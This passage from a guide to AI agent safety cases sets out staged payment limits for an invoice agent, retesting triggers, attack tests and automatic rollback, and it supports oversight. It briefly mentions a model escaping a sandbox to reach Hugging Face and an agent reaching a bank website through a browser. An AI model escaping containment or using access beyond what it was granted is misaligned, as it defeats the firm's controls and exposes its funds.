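To avoid a safety case that holds up only on paper, the director can ask someone outside the project to write the best argument against deployment. Barrett and colleagues did this for DeepMind's safety case and called the results counter-cases. A small firm can't put four person-months into the exercise, but a sceptical colleague with a week and full access might find a risk the project team forgot, such as the agent reaching the bank's website through a browser.

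### Expanding the agent's authority in stages

A firm doesn't have to prove everything before it starts, because it can give the agent a little authority and use the results to decide about the next step. With the tolerance and caps above, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to begin |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Process copies of old invoices, with no live access | A signed tolerance and a definition of a harmful event |
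| Drafting | Read live mail and prepare payments for a clerk to release | Replay errors that the team understands; a passed attack test, because live mail lets attackers in |
| Small payments | Pay up to £200, held overnight | 3,000 clean drafts; 60 planted errors, all caught; a successful stop drill |
| Full limit | Pay up to £2,000, with a daily total of £20,000 | A month of small payments in which the clerk caught every real error; a repeat of the attack test |

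At 200 invoices a day, 3,000 drafts take 15 working days. The team should count a draft as wrong even if the clerk corrected it, because the trial is testing the agent. The team should also have a second person check a sample, since a clerk who has released hundreds of correct drafts will tend to stop reading them.

On paper, the 3,000 drafts and 60 planted errors already support the £2,000 limit, which needed only 1,500 clean runs. A month at a £200 limit is still worthwhile because it shows whether the clerk catches real errors as well as planted ones, while each mistake costs a tenth as much. If the firm can't show that the morning check works, it needs 30,000 clean runs, or about 150 working days, before raising the limit.

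OpenAI similarly recommends that, before expanding an agent's access, a firm should document how the agent could credibly fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which sensitive actions need approval. Before granting broad autonomy, the firm should also practise responding to incidents, including a compromised tool and an attempt to send out sensitive data.

Firms should make one change to an agent's deployment at a time. If the agent gets a higher payment limit and access to the contracts folder in the same week, and a wrong payment follows, the firm won't know which change to reverse. Earlier evidence also remains more relevant when most of the system has stayed the same.

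Some agents should never reach the last stage, because the extra risk would bring almost no extra benefit. For example, an agent might save two hours of work a week at the £200 limit and only ten minutes more at £2,000.

### Changes that require new tests

The structure of the assurance case helps the firm decide what to test again, because each change affects some claims and leaves others alone:

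| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new model version | The error rate, starting with a replay, and every advisory check |
| A new tool, connector or permission | The list of routes and the attack test |
| An update to the harness, proxy or payment system | The limits and the attack test |
| A new kind of supplier, or many more invoices | The error rate on the new work, and the arithmetic behind the tolerance |
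| A new clerk or a different rota | The planted errors and the stop drill |

Growth is easy to overlook because the software does not change. If the firm doubles its invoices to 100,000 a year and keeps the same tolerance and caps, the tolerable error rate halves and the required number of clean runs doubles.

New model versions will be the most frequent trigger. The firm can keep 3,000 recent invoices with known answers and rerun them overnight when a new version arrives. A clean result supports the £200 limit straight away, so the agent can keep working at that level while the firm collects evidence from live invoices. The firm should replace some of the stored invoices every few months, or its developers will gradually tune the agent's instructions to that set. Where the provider allows it, the firm should also pin the model to a specific version so that it can choose when to update.

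The payment limits don't depend on the model, so in principle they still work after an update. But a much more capable model might find a flaw in the sandbox that its predecessor could not, as OpenAI's models did before they reached Hugging Face. If the new version is much better at finding software flaws, the firm should repeat the attack test as well.

The agent's authority also has to shrink automatically when something goes wrong. If a wrong payment gets past the clerk, or the log stops receiving entries, the payment system should immediately return the agent to drafting. OpenAI advises firms to write down in advance what is required to resume operation. For the invoice agent, that could be an explanation of the failure, a test in which the clerk catches a newly planted error of the same kind, and a new signature from the finance director.
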